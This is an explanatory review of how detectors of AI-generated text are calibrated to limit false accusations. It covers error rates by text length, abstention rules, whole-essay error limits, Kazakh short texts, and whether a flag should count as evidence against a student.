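Suppose the bin holds 99 human texts and the tolerated rate is 1%. If the new text scores higher than all 99, its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, and the detector flags it. If one human text scores at least as high, the p-value is 0.02 and the detector does not flag it. With only 98 human texts, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/99, slightly above 0.01, so the detector could never flag anything.

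The guarantee holds because a new human text from the same source as the other 99 is one of 100 human texts, each equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false flag is therefore at most 1%. This doesn't require independent tokens or normally distributed scores, which helps with Binoculars, whose human scores fit a normal curve badly. When Janga and Zhan set its threshold from a fitted curve, aiming for a 5% FPR, the actual rate was between 1.1% and 3.2%.

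The 1% is an average over all the samples of 99 texts the developer might have collected, and an unlucky sample gives a higher rate. In Janga and Zhan's simulation with 100 human texts, the true FPR was between 0.02% and 3.7% in the middle 95% of trials. With 2,000 texts, the range narrowed to 0.64–1.37%. So 99 texts are enough for a detector to be able to flag a text, but a university that wanted a rate reliably close to 1% would need a thousand or more in each bin.

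### Writers and kinds of text outside the guarantee

The guarantee is also an average over writers. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a detector with an average FPR of 1% could wrongly flag 10% of the essays by one student in ten and none by anyone else. Barber and colleagues explain that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual without assumptions about the data.

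A developer can protect large groups without identifying them, but only by requiring a much lower overall FPR. If the overall FPR is 0.1%, no group containing at least a tenth of the writers can have an FPR above 1%, because that group's errors alone would push the overall rate past 0.1%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this for predictions like the doctor's. The alternative is to calibrate separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to the group and having enough of their texts.

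Garland calculates how much limiting the FPR for every student would reduce a detector's TPR. In his example, the student who writes most like the language model is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from it. No detector's TPR can exceed its FPR on her work by more than 0.05, so limiting that FPR to 1% means catching at most 6% of machine texts. The distance is hypothetical, but the limit applies to any detector that uses only a single text as evidence.

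The guarantee also doesn't cover kinds of text missing from the sample. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on only one kind of text (news, scientific abstracts or forum answers), its FPR on other collections was generally higher than when they calibrated it on a broad mixture. But a mixture can still hide differences between kinds of text, as the gap between Wikipedia and news passages showed. A teacher who wants to judge short biology answers needs a sample of short biology answers, preferably written before ChatGPT was released.

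### What a constant error rate costs

Janga and Zhan calibrated three zero-shot detectors at each of six lengths, aiming for a 5% FPR. They repeated the test 300 times, each time dividing the documents differently between calibration and testing. The mean FPR stayed between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length, although the rate in a single test typically varied by up to 1.7 percentage points either way. The detectors' ability to find machine text was far from constant:

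| Tokens | Machine texts flagged by Binoculars | Machine texts flagged by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood flagged a slightly smaller share of machine texts than of human ones, so its flags were worthless even though its FPR was exactly on target. Binoculars did only slightly better. Given 900 human texts and 100 machine texts of 10 tokens each, it would flag about 45 human texts and 11 machine ones, so four in five of its flags would be false. At 200 tokens, it would flag about 45 human texts and 59 machine ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be false. Holding the FPR constant therefore doesn't make a flag on a sentence as reliable as a flag on a longer text.

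The length bins also have to be narrow. When Janga and Zhan used one Binoculars threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, it flagged 10.6% of the shortest human texts and 1.4% of the longest.

Setting separate thresholds by length sometimes improves detection across a collection of mixed lengths. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tended to get more suspicious scores, so a single threshold strict enough to avoid flagging long human texts let many short machine texts through. On one collection, with the false positive rate limited to 1%, correcting this with separate thresholds raised the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 50% to 76%.

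A better detector can miss less machine-generated text at the same false positive rate. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on eight kinds of writing and used human texts to set its threshold. They report a high true positive rate with false positives held at the chosen rate. However, Janga and Zhan point out that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues dropped texts of 20 words or fewer and did not study the effect of length.

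### Returning no verdict

If a detector catches very little machine text at some length, it can withhold a verdict on texts of that length. Janga and Zhan propose a rule for when to do this. The developer chooses a minimum acceptable TPR and tests the calibrated detector on known machine texts in each length bin. If even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the TPR is below the minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the bin.

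With a minimum of 80%, the rule returned no verdict for any detector at any tested length. The best result was Binoculars at 200 tokens, where the upper end of the interval was 60%, the only case to pass a minimum of 50%. With a minimum of 30%, all three detectors passed at 200 tokens and none passed at 100, where Binoculars just missed with 29.4%.

The rule protects honest writers even though it concerns missed machine text, because at a fixed FPR, a lower TPR means that a larger share of the flags are false. It also leaves the calibration guarantee intact, because it depends only on a text's length, not its score. The parliamentary study instead used its cut-off to withhold a verdict on individual paragraphs whose scores were too close to the dividing line.

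Using the upper end of the interval makes the rule lenient when the developer has tested few machine texts. If the detector caught five of ten, the interval would run from about 19% to 81%, so the bin would pass even the 80% minimum. Using the lower end would be safer. Either way, abstention leaves some text unchecked, and a student could avoid scrutiny by pasting only short passages.

### One error limit for a whole essay

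Even if the threshold for each paragraph is set so that only 1% of human-written paragraphs are flagged, a human-written essay of ten paragraphs has up to a 10% chance of at least one false flag. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit the chance of any false flag when a document is checked several times. The paper covers checks on successively longer openings of a document, which may use different detectors, but the same reasoning can be applied to separate paragraphs.

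The first method divides the tolerated error among the checks. With twelve equal checks and a total limit of 1%, each check gets a limit of about 0.083%, and it can't flag anything unless the calibration set has at least 1,199 human-written documents. Checking ten paragraphs would require 999 documents, and checking fifty sentences would require 4,999.

The second method sets the threshold using each essay's highest paragraph score. A developer would record the score of the most suspicious paragraph in each of 99 human essays, and flag a paragraph in a new essay only if it scored above all 99. This needs far fewer essays because each essay's highest score already reflects all its chances of producing a false flag. If the paragraphs differ in length, the developer must first put their scores on a common scale.

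Mandap and colleagues ran no experiments, so they do not report how much machine text either method would miss. The simulated detector from earlier gives a rough idea for the first method. Dividing a 1% limit among ten paragraphs would lower the detector's TPR on 100-token machine paragraphs from 31% to about 11%. Dividing the limit among fifty sentences would lower its TPR on 20-token machine sentences from 7% to about 0.3%. The detector would then rarely flag the student's honest sentences, but it would also miss almost every pasted one.

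### Short texts in Kazakh

A trained detector can do much better than that on short text, but it faces the same trade-off. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained the language model mDeBERTa to detect machine-generated Kazakh and tested it on 394 human excerpts of 50 words, all from before ChatGPT, and on machine excerpts of the same length. At its default threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of the 50-word human excerpts.

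The training data caused part of the problem. Of the machine passages, 18.5% were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so the detector could treat shortness as a sign of machine text. Ozaman therefore shortened half of the human training passages to lengths typical of machine passages, and shortened some passages of both kinds to between 40 and 120 words. He also calibrated the threshold, first on full-length human passages and later on passages shortened to the length of the text being judged. The table shows the effect of these changes on 50-word texts, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

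| Version of the detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | False share of flags if 5% of texts are machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 24.4% | 99.5% | 82% |
| Threshold calibrated on full-length human text | 1.0% | 67.5% | 22% |
| Training on other scripts | 5.6% | 95.7% | 53% |
| Length-matched training | 3.6% | 94.2% | 42% |
| Length-specific thresholds | 1.3% | 67.3% | 27% |

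The last step lowered the FPR from 3.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered the TPR from 94.2% to 67.3%, so the detector went from missing about one machine-generated text in seventeen to missing about one in three.

The order of the rows makes length-matched training look more effective than it was. Calibrating the threshold had already cut the FPR to 1.0%. The FPR rose when Ozaman trained the detector to handle Kazakh's new Latin alphabet and look-alike letters, and length-matched training then reversed part of that rise. Length-specific thresholds without length-matched training gave an FPR of 1.5% and a TPR of 79.4%. This is arguably better than the result in the last row, since the difference between FPRs of 1.3% and 1.5% is only one text out of 394.

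These rates may not apply to student writing. The human texts came from the web, and when Ozaman checked a sample of 52, he judged only 33 to be valid examples of human Kazakh. Some of the others were cut off or read like machine translation. The 391 passages he used to set the thresholds also included no educational writing.

### Fixing the tolerated error first

When detectors have different thresholds, comparing them is difficult because one may catch more machine text simply by flagging more of everything. Jabarian and Imas propose that the person making the rule begin with a "policy cap", the highest FPR they will accept. They then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much machine text it misses. The table shows the results for passages by Claude Opus 4:

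| Detector | Missed at a 0.01% cap | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| OriginalityAI | 51.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 output | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The FPR cap can change which detector looks better. At a 1% cap, GPTZero missed far fewer machine-generated passages than OriginalityAI, but it could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. Its FPR was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because the human texts it misjudged got scores near the maximum.

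The 0.01% column needs some caution. The cap allows one false flag in 10,000 human passages, but the test had only 1,992, so a single false flag gives a rate of 0.05%, which was Pangram's rate under this cap. As in their main results, Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the passages they were testing, which makes every detector look better than it is.

A policy cap also doesn't limit errors at each length unless the sample accounts for length. About half of the human passages were excerpts from novels, averaging 967 words, so a detector could meet a 1% cap overall while exceeding it on short answers. Combining the two methods by setting a separate threshold for each length under the same cap would solve this.

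### Choosing a rule

A school or publisher setting a rule has to choose the unit of text first, because the other choices depend on it. If the rule uses sentences or paragraphs to locate machine text, the limit on false positives should still apply to the whole document, or to all of a student's work if a single flag can start a case.

The minimum length should come from tests of each detector. Janga and Zhan's results would rule out most uses of their zero-shot detectors below 200 tokens, while Pangram's results on passages under 50 words suggest that it could judge much shorter text. Software may also set its own minimum, as Turnitin does.

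The tolerated FPR is easier to choose when it is expressed as a number of people. If 2,000 students hand in honest essays, a 1% rate means about 20 false flags and a 0.1% rate means about two. The website that hosts Zhou and colleagues' detector defaults to 5%, which would mean about 100 false flags. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education, partly so that students who only use a grammar checker are unlikely to be flagged.

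A detector's claimed false positive rate also needs checking on new human texts. Mandap and colleagues calculate that a detector must judge 2,995 such texts without a false flag before one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. By the same formula, showing that it is below 1% takes 299 texts. A school could collect 299 old essays, but few could collect 2,995 old answers of the right length and kind.

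### Whether a flag should count against a person

The case for counting a flag as evidence rests on the best detectors. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram flagged 99.6% of Claude Opus 4 texts, so a flag was about 200 times as likely on a machine text as on a human one. If one essay in ten came from a machine, about 96% of flagged essays would be machine-generated. Schools act on weaker evidence, and a teacher's suspicion also has an error rate, which is usually unmeasured. Ignoring flags altogether would also be unfair to students who follow the rules.

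But the 96% is an average over a group of essays, so it doesn't show whether the student at a hearing is among the writers whose work the detector misclassifies. Mandap and colleagues add that a flag shows only that a text is unusual compared with a particular sample of human writing. Since people outside that sample can also write unusual text, the researchers conclude that a flag alone cannot establish AI authorship or misconduct.

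An accused student also has little to argue against. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) calls detectors unfalsifiable and criticises the false parallel with plagiarism software. A plagiarism report identifies a source that anyone can compare with the essay, but a detector's score does not. Calibrating a detector on old essays partly answers this objection by measuring its error rate, but a school still cannot check whether the verdict on a particular essay is wrong.

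Garland and Ozaman oppose using a detector's output as the only evidence of misconduct, and Janga and Zhan say no decision about a person should rest on a short-text detector alone. Ozaman would treat a flag as "grounds for a conversation, never as proof". This seems right for short texts, where even a well-calibrated detector may produce many false flags for each true one. For long texts and the best detectors, the stronger reason not to rely on a flag alone is that better evidence is often available. Garland suggests drafts, an oral defence and comparison with a student's other work, all of which give a teacher evidence about the particular writer.

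The conversation can also harm an honest student. She may find it frightening, and a teacher who has seen the flag may interpret her answers less generously. It helps only if she can clear herself, for instance by showing drafts or explaining her argument. Having no drafts should not count as confirmation of the flag, because many people write without keeping any.

A second detector is a poor substitute for such evidence because it may misclassify the same style. In the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged fewer than three of the same essays.
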